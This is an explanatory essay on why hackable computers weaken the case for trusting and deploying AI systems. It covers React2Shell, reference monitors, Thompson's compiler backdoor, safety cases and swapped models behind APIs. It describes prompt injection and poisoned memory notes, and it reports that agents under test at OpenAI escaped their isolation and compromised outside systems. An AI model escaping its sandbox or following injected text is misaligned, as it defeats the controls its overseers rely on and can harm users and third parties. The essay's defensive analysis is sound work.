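# Cybersecurity and trust in advanced AI: why a system that can be hacked weakens the case for deploying it

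## What hacking is, what an AI system is made of, and where the idea began

Hacking here means making a computer system do something its owner has not allowed. Computer security is the work of preventing hacks, detecting them, and repairing the damage. An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software running on computers, so it can be hacked too. People deciding whether to deploy one (put it to work outside the laboratory) have to predict how it will behave, mostly from tests. The results describe the system as it was tested. If a stranger can later rewrite its instructions or swap one of its parts, nobody knows how far those results still apply. Since about 2015, some researchers, including the physicist Max Tegmark, have argued that people cannot really trust advanced AI while it runs on computers that are easy to hack.

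### One flaw, from discovery to repair

React is a widely used code library for building websites. Part of it runs on the server, the machine that answers visitors' browsers. When a browser sends a request, React unpacks it, turns it into a call to a function on the server, and returns the result. In November 2025 a security researcher, Lachlan Davidson, reported a fault in the unpacking. According to React (2025), anyone could make the server run code of their choosing by sending a specially crafted request, without an account or password. Security researchers call this remote code execution. The fault, catalogued as CVE-2025-55182 and nicknamed React2Shell, received the top score of 10.0 on the standard severity scale.

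A fault of this kind is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner has not allowed. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. For example, a menu that opens in the wrong place annoys visitors but gives nobody any power over the server. A system's exposure depends on its attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can put something into it or take something out. An owner can easily misjudge this exposure. A site whose programmers had never written a server function could still be open to React2Shell, because the React code that receives requests for server functions might be there anyway.

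An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a zero-day if no fix exists when someone finds it or when others start using it. React2Shell was a zero-day when Davidson reported it on 29 November through Meta's bug bounty, a scheme in which a company invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities. A criminal who discovered it would have had good reason to keep it secret. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a manual from the US standards institute NIST, notes that software may at any time contain vulnerabilities its users do not know about, so an organisation accepts some of this risk by using software.

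Meta's staff confirmed the report on 30 November, and React's developers had a patch, a change to the software that corrects the fault, on 1 December. They spent two days preparing hosting companies and other projects, then released the patch and announced the flaw together on 3 December. The announcement increased the risk to anyone who had not yet updated because, as Souppaya and Scarfone explain, attackers are more likely to build exploits for a vulnerability once it is public. Davidson held back the technical details to give people time to update. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) describes a first wave of supposed exploits that worked only on sites whose programmers had already exposed something dangerous. A real exploit appeared about 30 hours after the announcement. CyberScoop's *React2Shell fallout spreads to sensitive targets as public exploits hit all-time high* reports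 that two weeks later the security firm VulnCheck had confirmed nearly 200 working exploits, a record for any catalogued flaw.

Installing a patch is the slow step. React's developers could write the patch, but each site's owner had to install it, and owners wait for a scheduled outage, test the update first, or have to update something else before it. Some did not know they needed it. Next.js, a popular framework built on React, carries its own copy of React, and Davidson warned that many of the tools that check a site's components for known flaws would miss it there. Owners who had updated promptly had to update again after 11 December, when React (2025) announced two further, less serious flaws that researchers had found while trying to break the first patch. In April 2026, four months after the first patch was released, the security group Talos described one campaign that had used React2Shell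 to break into at least 766 machines and collect the passwords and keys on them.

*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's national incident-response team, JPCERT/CC, describes a break-in at one server. Two days after the vulnerability was announced, someone installed a program that used the server to mine cryptocurrency. Over the next two days, other attackers added backdoors (hidden ways of getting back in) and tools for controlling the machine remotely. The owner noticed none of this until a user reported that somebody had replaced the site's page with a warning, in four languages, that it had a vulnerability and needed patching at once. Investigators counted suspicious requests from more than 100 addresses, but the server's logs had not kept the contents of the requests, so they had to guess at their purpose from clues such as the size of the server's replies.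 One of the attackers' files was already gone, and nobody could tell what it had done.

A server in this condition is compromised, meaning an unauthorised party has gained some control over it. Patching closes the vulnerability but does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so JPCERT/CC advises owners to look for intruders as well as to patch.

A threat model describes who might attack a system, with what access and resources, and for what purpose. The people mining cryptocurrency wanted free computing power, and presumably any other server would have suited them as well. CyberScoop reported that Google's analysts also saw at least five Chinese espionage groups using the same flaw. Defences that are good enough against the miners may do very little against a state that wants something in particular, so calling a system "secure" means little without specifying which attackers it is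 secure against.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

The core of a modern AI system is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A large language model, which reads and writes text, has billions of them. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. The model needs other software to run. This software loads the weights onto machines with specialised chips, passes text to the model and returns its output. The system also includes the web servers, user accounts and databases that any online service has.

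A company that deploys a model usually also writes standing instructions for it, often called the system prompt. The software places this text before every conversation to set out the model's job and limits. Anyone who can edit the text can change how the system behaves without changing the model's weights.

Many systems now also have tools, which are programs the model can call to search the web, send email, change files or run code. A model connected to tools is an agent. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the first joint guidance from those countries on securing agents. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes agents as able to interpret information, make decisions and act on their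 own. TechInformed adds that some can create further agents for parts of a task, with no person continuously involved. The old security rule of least privilege, that a component should get only the permissions its task requires, applies most directly to tools. For example, an agent that sorts email does not need permission to delete it.

Stored memory and logs are two parts of an AI system that are easy to overlook. Stored memory is the notes the system keeps from one session and reads in later ones, so a false note can keep misleading it long after someone planted it. Logs record what came in, what the model produced and which tools it used. The Japanese investigators were stuck because their logs lacked the contents of the requests. Anyone trying to work out why an agent sent a certain email would have much the same problem without the text the agent had read beforehand. That text matters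 because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, so an attacker can place text in that material to try to make the model follow it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

So an AI system has all the attack surface of an ordinary web service, plus some of its own. In March 2026, the developers of Langflow, a popular free framework for building agents, had to deal with a vulnerability of the same type as React2Shell. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that the first attack on decoy machines set up by the security firm Sysdig came within 20 hours of the announcement. An attacker was extracting sensitive data before the 25th hour, and none of this required any knowledge of how a language model works.

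### Where the idea came from

The worry that people would need a reason to trust autonomous software is older than any of these systems, and at first it did not involve hackers. The computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) warned in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* that "society will reject autonomous agents" without a believable way to make them safe. They had in mind agents that do harm while carrying out orders, such as a robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller in the middle of a busy highway, or a software agent that deletes irreplaceable documents when told to free up disk space.

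Their remedy was a type of rule they called dont-disturb. Take a condition C, for instance that a file either has a copy on tape or still exists on the disk. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every file that met C at the start still meets it after each step. Before adding an action to the plan, the planning program checks the action's effects against every such rule. If it finds a conflict, it must either prevent the harm, for example by copying the file to tape first, or leave the action out, even if it then fails to carry out a human's order. A weaker rule, restore, requires only that the agent put things back when it has finished, and direct orders override it.

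These exact guarantees rest on two assumptions, which Weld and Etzioni state openly. The agent has complete and correct information about the starting state of the world, and it is the only cause of change. An attacker is a second cause of change. An attacker who added a false record that a document was on tape would cause the agent to delete the document while following its rule exactly. The paper does not discuss attackers, but it names weakening these assumptions as the most important open problem.

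Attackers entered the picture two decades later. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a text that dates from 2015 and was the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures, quoted the 1994 warning and followed it directly with a list of four ways in which an AI system may fail to perform as people want, each with its own field of research:

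- Verification is about proving that a system has certain formal properties: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity is about whether a system that meets its formal requirements still does unwanted things: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security is about preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".
- Control is about keeping meaningful human control once the system is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

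Security is the only one of the four areas not framed as a question the builder asks. This makes sense because it is the only one where the problem starts with someone else. Security also affects the other three areas. Russell and colleagues write a verification result in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". They consider the case where φ is false because the designers misjudged the world, but an attacker looks for the part of φ that is easiest to make false.

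The agenda's short-term passage on security runs to three paragraphs. It predicts that AI systems, as they take on more critical roles, will make up a growing share of the attack surface, and that attackers will probably use AI themselves. Much of the rest concerns ordinary bugs. Low-level security, Russell and colleagues argue, is closely tied to how far engineers can verify a program and free it of errors, and they point to a US defence research project, SAFE, that set out to build hardware and software together so as to rule out whole types of flaw. They did not expect perfection from this, since verification is only as strong as its assumptions, but they thought it could cut down on vulnerabilities like Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 bug in the software that encrypts web traffic. They suggested using such systems first where safety is at stake and the extra cost is worth paying. The passage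 also proposes using AI to detect intrusions and to find flaws in code, and it foresees that AI systems in networks will have to work out which other systems to trust. It has nothing on stealing a model or on hiding instructions in what a model reads. In 2015 that was a reasonable omission, but it means the passage covers the React half of the problem much better than the half peculiar to AI. (A separate, long-term passage takes up security for far more capable systems.)

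Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) put the concern in plain language. The list of 23 principles, from a conference in California, includes a call to fund research on how to make future AI systems robust, "so that they do what we want without malfunctioning or getting hacked". This is a question for researchers and places no condition on products. The sixth principle comes closer to setting a condition. It holds that AI systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible", which allows considerable leeway.

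Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, made the point to a general audience in a 2018 talk, transcribed in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. He asked everyone whose computer had ever crashed to raise a hand, then said that as people put AI in charge of more decisions and infrastructure, they need to turn "today's buggy and hackable computers" into systems "that we can really trust". Otherwise the technology may malfunction, or "get hacked and be turned against us". He did not think security was enough, and also called for work on value alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that match those of people. He thought the real threat from machines of human-level ability was competence at the wrong goals. Earlier in the talk he had called learning from mistakes "a lousy strategy" for technology that powerful. The React2Shell episode was an example of learning from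 mistakes, and it went rather well by the software industry's standards. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark*, he said engineers trust rockets because they understand the physics. He wants machine-learning systems that affect people's lives to have "earned our trust" through equally deep understanding, with proofs for the most safety-critical ones.

The 1994 warning has not held up well as a forecast. Organisations are adopting agents without waiting for a credible way to make them safe, and the six agencies wrote their guidance for those organisations. Its main instruction, which TinyFish quotes, is that until security practices and evaluation methods mature, organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and prioritise containment and the ability to undo actions over efficiency. This advice is sensible, but it is less useful for a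 system whose mistakes nobody can undo.

The standard also cannot be that a system has no vulnerabilities. Almost no large piece of software would meet it, yet people rely every day on banks and hospitals that run such software, mostly without regret. The old warning still leaves open how secure a system must be before people may reasonably rely on it.

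## Trusted, trustworthy, safe and secure: what the words mean

Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the security of the system it belongs to. A component can be trusted in this sense without deserving it. It is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it can be relied on. React's unpacking code was a trusted component of every site that ran it, because a fault in that code could let an attacker take control of the server. In December 2025, the owners of those sites learned that the code was not trustworthy.

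To most people "trusted" sounds like praise, which causes confusion. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces the word's history in computing. In the 1980s trusted components were the ones "that can hurt you", and trustworthy ones came with evidence that they would not. By 2004 the glossary of the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, switched from one word to the other within a single definition. Programmers also call code with many privileges "trusted code", which a listener can easily take to mean that the code deserves them.

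A component is trusted for a security rule if its misbehavior could break that rule. For example, an email agent might have a rule that it must never delete a message. If the surrounding software carries out any delete command the model outputs, the model is trusted for this rule, even if the owner insists that nobody trusts it. If the software has no way to delete messages, the model is not trusted for this rule, however erratic it is, though it may still be trusted for another, such as keeping the messages private. Engineers want as few trusted components as possible because each one could break a security rule.

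*Trust in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 1999), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, applied "trustworthy" to whole systems. A trustworthy system does what people expect, and nothing else, despite disruptions in its surroundings, mistakes by users and operators, and attacks. The committee warned that assembling trustworthy parts is not enough to make a system trustworthy. For example, an AI agent may have one tool that reads private files and another that posts text to the web. Even if each tool works exactly as specified, together they can publish the files.

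### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

The trusted computing base is all the parts of a system that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. The US Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, defined it as all the protection mechanisms in a computer, including hardware, that together enforce its security policy. *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (2008) explains that such an evaluation is meant to check the systems an organisation relies on for critical work. A narrow reading of the Orange Book's definition would leave out React's unpacking code, which contained the React2Shell flaw, because nobody thought of that code as a protection mechanism. The code belongs in the base because it could still break the protection.

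The idea of keeping the base small is older than the Orange Book. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted a single computer to serve people with different security clearances at the same time, and to let them run programs of their own. The danger was a malicious user with a legitimate account. James Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the answer of a panel of experts, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to read, change or run something, the monitor checks the attempt against a table. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each file, program or device, and in each cell the permitted actions, such as "read". The panel required three things of any working version:

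- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every access. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security machinery and must meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

The panel applied these requirements to a commercial machine, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with this protection switched off. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check completely and testers had already broken into it several times.

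A larger base is more likely to contain a flaw that breaks the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that every thousand instructions independently have a 1% chance of containing such a flaw. A base of 5,000 instructions then has about a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of being free of these flaws, while a base of 250,000 has about an 8% chance (0.99²⁵⁰). Interactions add to the larger base's risk, since five blocks of code can interact in 10 pairs and 250 blocks in 31,125. The Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines, although any one machine runs only part of them.

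The Air Force had hired people to try to break into systems, and every known "tiger team" had succeeded. Anderson's panel thought that even a failed attempt would prove nothing about a system's security, because any flaws the team missed would still be there. This is a little harsh, since failure by a skilled team with plenty of time is some evidence of security, though hardly enough to certify a machine that holds military secrets.

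A reference monitor has limits even when it works perfectly. The panel's version assumed that the system had identified its users correctly, that guards and locks protected the machine, and that the hardware did not fail. The monitor also enforces only the rules people give it. If an email agent is allowed to send email, the monitor will approve a message that an attacker's hidden text caused the agent to write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, applies the reference monitor to agents and leaves the AI model outside the trusted base. According to the paper, verifying that a formal policy captures what a user meant by an instruction in ordinary language is an open research problem. An agent's proper permissions change with each request, so an administrator cannot fill in the table in advance, as was possible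 in 1972.

### Ken Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler, itself a program, translates the source into a binary, the string of numbers that the machine runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a published award lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that someone can read the source of a login program, find nothing wrong, and still know little about the binary.

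Thompson built the attack from two harmless ingredients. The first is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source, including any amount of extra text added to it. The second relies on the C compiler being written in C, so each new version has to be compiled by the previous one. Thompson's example is the symbol \v, which stands for the vertical tab character. An old compiler cannot translate source that uses \v, so the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. After that, the source can use \v in place of 11. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler still translates \v to 11 because the compiler binary that built it did.

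The attack puts a password in the place of the number 11:

1. Thompson adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program. When the compiler translates that program, the resulting binary accepts the user's real password and also one that Thompson knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
2. He adds a second piece of code that recognises the source of the compiler itself. When the compiler translates that, it inserts both pieces into the new binary, using the self-copying trick.
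3. He compiles the altered source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He deletes both pieces from the source.

The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean. Yet whenever someone rebuilds the compiler from that source, the installed binary does the rebuilding and puts both pieces back. Examining the binary may not help either. Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, describes a victim who turned the binaries back into readable instructions and still saw no sign of tampering, because the compiler had also rigged the tool that did the conversion.

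So the login program's trusted computing base includes the compiler, the compiler that built that compiler, and every earlier compiler in the chain. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not totally create themselves. He added that he could have planted the bug in any program that handles other programs, or even in a chip's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect. Taken literally, his conclusion rules out using computers at all. Reading source code is still useful, because most vulnerabilities, including React2Shell, are in the source, where a careful reader can find them. But Thompson's example shows that clean source code is evidence about a program only if there is also some reason to rely on the tools that built it. Anderson's panel had asked for roughly this in 1972, when it wanted compilers that were either certified free of trapdoors or open to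 independent checks of their output.

David A. Wheeler worked out a defence against Thompson's attack after security specialists had repeated for two decades that there was none. The method is called diverse double-compiling, and his page on it, *trusting trust*, includes the abstract of a 2009 dissertation that calls the earlier countermeasures "grossly inadequate". Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler and S its published source code. The checker first compiles S with T, a second compiler of independent origin. The result, B₁, should behave as S specifies, although its binary looks quite different from A because T translates code in its own way. The checker then compiles S with B₁ to produce B₂. If A was faithfully built from S, A and B₁ are two versions of the same compiler and will translate S identically, so B₂ should match, bit for bit, what A produces from S. If A contains Thompson's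 trick and T does not, the two outputs will differ.

A difference can have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that writes the date into its output, so the method needs a compiler that produces the same binary every time. A match rules out Thompson's trick unless T contains the same trick, aimed at the same compiler. Because T only needs to be free of that trick, it can be slow, obscure and unfit for everyday use. To escape detection, an attacker would have to plant the trick in advance in every compiler a checker might pick. Even after a match, S may still contain a visible flaw, so somebody has to read it.

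Wheeler's method lets people check compilers instead of trusting them, but it has not changed habits much. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, ran Thompson's original code and remarked that even for open-source systems such as Linux "approximately no one" checks that the distributed binaries match the source. In 2009 researchers identified a real attack of this kind, a worm called Induc that attacked the Delphi compiler to insert its own code into the programs people built with it. Model weights are harder to check than compilers. Training produces them from data and code, roughly as a compiler produces a binary from source, but repeating a large training run rarely gives identical numbers, so a checker usually can't verify the weights by comparing them bit for bit.

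### Safety and security

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) write in *Security-Informed Safety* that, broadly speaking, safety protects the environment from the system, and security protects the system from the environment. A system can have one without the other.

An agent can be secure and still unsafe. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to plan the day efficiently. The agent cancels a doctor's appointment and some family events because they do not count as productive. Nobody has broken in, and even a perfect reference monitor would allow the cancellations because the agent has permission to edit the calendar.

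Whether a system can be safe without being secure depends on which harms count. The Japanese server on which intruders mined cryptocurrency was not secure. Schneider's committee defined safety as not causing physical harm to people or property, and by that definition the server remained safe. Ghosh and colleagues also count financial loss and damaged reputations, so by their definition the break-in was a safety failure too. A clearer example is a lobby screen that shows only the weather. An intruder could make it show the wrong weather, but that would probably do little harm.

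Safety and security can also conflict. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security controls may interfere with the reliability and availability that safety requires. Take an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein. If its controls lock after three wrong passwords, they keep out an intruder, but also a nurse who has to stop the pump in an emergency. Patching creates a less obvious conflict. Attackers move fast once a flaw is public, so installing a fix at once is better for security. But the evidence that a pump is safe comes from tests of a particular version, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that after even a "small" software change, it can be tricky to show that the device is equivalent to the tested one. Whenever a new version of the model comes out, the owner of an AI system faces the same choice between updating at once and keeping the version that was tested.

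Security failures can differ from the failures safety engineers have long dealt with, because an attack can make several components fail together. Schneider's committee described availability as surviving uncorrelated failures, and security as resisting attacks that may be correlated. Suppose a plant has three controllers, any one of which can shut it down safely, and each breaks down on one day in a thousand. If the breakdowns are independent, the probability that all three fail on a given day is one in a billion. If all three run the same software, an attacker with one exploit can disable them together, and that figure no longer applies.

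Attackers also respond to what a system is worth. *Schneider on Security*, a textbook by the chair of that committee, points out that nobody can change the rate of earthquakes or of stray particles striking a chip, whereas growing dependence on computers makes them more attractive to attack.

### An AI that misbehaves without an attacker

The calendar agent misunderstood its task. It is harder to say whether safety or security has failed when an AI, with no outsider involved, gets around the limits its owner set.

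The answer depends on what counts as the system. If the system includes the model, the trouble starts inside it and threatens the world outside, so it is a safety failure. If the system is the servers, files and tools that the model can reach, the model is part of their environment and the same event is a security breach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the second view. Its security requirements are the same whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker's manipulation, a model error, or a model whose aims differ from people's. It also treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted base, and cites an incident in which agents under test at OpenAI got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

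This is the right attitude for someone building the lock, which should hold whoever tries the door, but the cause still matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the model. If a stranger's hidden text caused the misbehaviour, tests without that text may still describe the model correctly, and the remedy is to keep such text out or limit what it can do. If the model misbehaved unprompted, the tests missed something about the model itself. A lock also covers only actions that pass through it. It wouldn't stop a model from giving a doctor subtly bad advice, because the model can do that without opening a forbidden file. The paper leaves deception within models outside its scope.

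Ghosh and colleagues define safety as the broader aim of preventing harm from misalignment (aims that differ from people's), misuse or error, and security as protection against adversaries. They say they will use the two terms interchangeably because both kinds of failure can hurt users. That is reasonable for a company listing its risks, but less helpful in an argument about hacking, where the claim is that an outsider can spoil a system that would otherwise have behaved well.

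### Warranted and actual confidence

Assurance is the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in a system. Ross Anderson's standard textbook, *Security Engineering*, uses the word for the resulting estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way. The estimate can draw on who built the system and how, and on records such as bug reports, breach reports and insurance claims. Because it covers only a particular kind of failure, good evidence that a drug pump will not deliver a double dose by accident does not show that an attacker cannot make it deliver one.

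Schneider's committee was more sceptical about estimating likelihoods. Tests can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain, and mathematical analysis was practical only for small systems or specific properties. Every method also required designers to know what "correct" meant before they had finished building, which the committee considered unrealistic. It recommended improving assurance without claiming to measure it. The committee probably had the stronger argument about attacks, because a breach record covers only past attackers, and the next one may have a new exploit.

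Assurance supports warranted confidence, the degree of confidence that the evidence justifies. Actual confidence is what people feel and show in their actions. Gollmann observes that people come to trust complicated technology through experience rather than by understanding it. Experience is a poor guide to security, because successful intrusions often go unnoticed. In the 1990s the US Defense Information Systems Agency tested the military's own computers by attacking them. Schneider's committee reported the agency's figures, which showed that staff detected and reported only about one attack in 150. Someone who judged those computers by the number of reported attacks would have felt much safer than the evidence justified. Fear can also be miscalibrated. The committee suspected that newspapers preferred stories about hackers to stories about more common causes of breakdowns.

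React2Shell shows the difference between the two kinds of confidence. Before Davidson found the flaw, a site owner had decent grounds for relying on React, such as its wide use and its experienced developers. That confidence was warranted but mistaken, which can happen whenever evidence is incomplete. When the public evidence changed on 3 December, confidence in an unpatched site stopped being warranted within the hour, though owners who had not read the news still felt as confident as they had the day before.

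The statement that hackable computers undermine confidence in AI can therefore mean two things. As a claim about reasons, it means that the evidence does not justify relying on a system while outsiders can take it over. A working exploit supports this claim whether or not users hear of it. As a claim about behaviour, it means that people will hesitate to use such systems or stop using them. Only evidence about people, such as surveys and adoption figures, can settle that. Weld and Etzioni made the second kind of claim when they predicted that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe. Tegmark is talking about reasons when he asks for machines that have "earned our trust", so the popularity of agents does not show that they meet his demand.

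## The argument that a hackable system cannot support a safety claim

As a claim about reasons, the argument against relying on hackable AI has five premises:

1. A decision to deploy an AI system rests on a claim about how it will behave in future.
2. Tests support that claim only for the configuration people tested and the range of inputs they tried.
3. An attacker can change the configuration or the inputs.
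4. The chance that an attacker will do so is neither small nor well measured.
5. The harm from a takeover grows with the system's abilities and permissions.

If all five are true, nobody is entitled to more confidence in a system's safety than its security allows.

Engineers in dangerous industries have to write down the claim in the first premise and defend it in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a typical top-level claim for AI, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk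 throughout its life. Feakins and colleagues complain that the cases written for advanced AI concentrate on the moment of release, and in effect call a system safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. Engineers don't defend the safety of aircraft engines that way. Attackers make the problem more serious because they have the system's whole working life to find what the developer missed.

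A numerical example illustrates the second premise. Suppose testers draw 4,600 requests at random from the kind the system will receive, and it handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would pass only about 1% of the time (0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰), so the testers can be fairly sure that the rate is lower. But this reasoning assumes that the same system will be running later and that later requests will come from the same mix. Even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000, an attacker who finds one of the failing requests can send it all day, and the system may fail every time. The testers measured how often ordinary users would run into a failure by chance, whereas the attacker causes one deliberately. An attacker who can replace the weights or rewrite the standing instructions has an even easier job, because the test results then describe a system that is no longer running.

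The likelihood of a break-in depends on the owner's defences and on who wants to get in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that security varies across AI developers and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The likelihood is hard to measure, partly because a skilled intruder goes unnoticed.

The harm depends on what the intruder controls. In December 2015, intruders in the computers of Ukrainian power companies disconnected 30 substations and cut off about 80,000 customers (Bloomfield et al., 2016). Intruders with access only to the billing system could not have cut the power. With an AI agent, the harm also depends on the model's abilities, since a hijacker can use any skill the model has.

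### What attackers do to a safety case

Bloomfield and colleagues applied the same reasoning in 2013 to a device such as an infusion pump. They began with an ordinary safety case, drawn as a tree of claims. The top claim was that the pump, once in use, delivers its service acceptably. The two claims below it were that the pump is acceptable now and that it will stay acceptable.

For the pump to be acceptable now, the hospital has to buy a sound pump, configure it properly and train the nurses. Nobody evaluates every pump, so the claim that the ward's pump is sound depends on an example pump having passed its evaluation and on the supply chain delivering pumps equivalent to that example. The claim that the pump will remain acceptable depends on detecting and responding to events such as a failed component.

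They then assumed that someone might attack the pump. The hazards stayed the same, since an overdose does the same harm whoever causes it, but the likelihoods changed and the tree grew. The pump must now not help anyone attack it or anything else, and it must keep information confidential, partly because leaked design details could make an attack easier. The case has to cover both malicious and benign events and state who the attackers are and what resources they have, which the original case could leave vague. The evidence also needs protection, because a software tool could insert malicious code, as Thompson's compiler did, or be made to withhold what it finds.

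The example is a simplified outline that isn't based on a real pump. It shows where a safety case depends on security, but not how often real cases fail for that reason. The method also works for quite different products. Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, applied it to a fast-food coffee cup, which contains no software. Their original case assumed that the cup contained no toxic material, so that they could concentrate on burns. A poisoner could make that assumption false. A lid that survives an accidental knock is also less reassuring if someone may have damaged it on purpose. The revised case adds tamper-evident packaging and vetting for people with access to the store room. The original case left these out because they would have cost more than the risk of accidents alone justified.

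Britain's National Protective Security Authority now tells industry that a safety case without security is "incomplete and unconvincing". Two of the claims about the pump matter particularly for AI.

One is that the delivered system is equivalent to the tested one. Bloomfield and colleagues kept its wording when they added attackers, but singled it out as especially significant for security. Many customers use an AI model through an API, which lets them send text and get text back but never shows them the weights. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different pattern of answers from the weights Meta had released. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 connections to well-known models through unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check.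 On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when bought from Google and about 37% when bought from the resellers. Measured harmfulness also differed, in some cases reaching nearly twice the official figure.

None of this involved a hacker. A provider may compress a model to save money, or add features to it, and some resellers apparently sell one model under another's name. But if customers can miss a swap made to save money, they can also miss a malicious one. Tests for swaps are improving. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit that sends 200 requests and measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. When a provider answered 10% of requests with a different model, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In another setting, where the substitute was the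 previous release of the same model, the audit almost never caught it. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so the audit can't be used on most commercial models. And an attacker could alter far fewer than 10% of the answers. If the altered behaviour appears in one request in 100,000, an audit of 200 ordinary requests has about a 0.2% chance of encountering it.

An owner who holds the weight files can detect changes to them by computing a short digital fingerprint before testing and again before use, since any change to the files changes the fingerprint. This works well unless the attacker also controls the software that computes the fingerprint, but it doesn't detect changes to the tools and instructions around the model.

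The other claim is that the system stays safe as threats change. A system can stop being secure even if nobody changes it. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed". As with React2Shell, earlier confidence had been justified but wrong. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports the US government's assessment that recent AI advances do not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography, so owners have time to replace it. Bloomfield and colleagues had expected controls to weaken in this way as attackers and technology improved, and thought this might shorten the working life of installed equipment. A security claim therefore needs a review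 date.

### A floor under the risk

Simple arithmetic shows how much a possible takeover matters. Let c be the probability that someone compromises the system during a year, and h the probability of serious harm that year if they do. Let u be the probability of serious harm if they don't. The total yearly risk is then

(1 − c) × u + c × h

The first term cannot be negative, so the risk is at least c × h, even if the AI never errs when left alone. If c is 2% and h is 20%, the minimum risk is 0.4%, or 1 in 250. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured c or h for a real system. If the owner's target is 1 in 10,000, this minimum is 40 times the target. If monitoring catches 90% of compromises before they cause harm, the minimum falls to 0.04%, which is still four times the target.

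The owner would have to catch 97.5% of compromises in time to reach the target by monitoring alone. Hardening alone would have to reduce c to 0.05%, or one compromise in 2,000 years. Cutting the agent's permissions alone would have to reduce h to 0.5%. In practice an owner would combine the three. With any of these approaches, the remaining risk from compromise would use up the whole allowance, leaving none for the AI's own mistakes.

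Nobody knows c, but the argument doesn't need a precise figure. If h is 20%, the floor is twice the target when c is 0.1% and 200 times the target when c is 10%. An owner who knows only that c lies in that range therefore cannot claim that the system meets the target.

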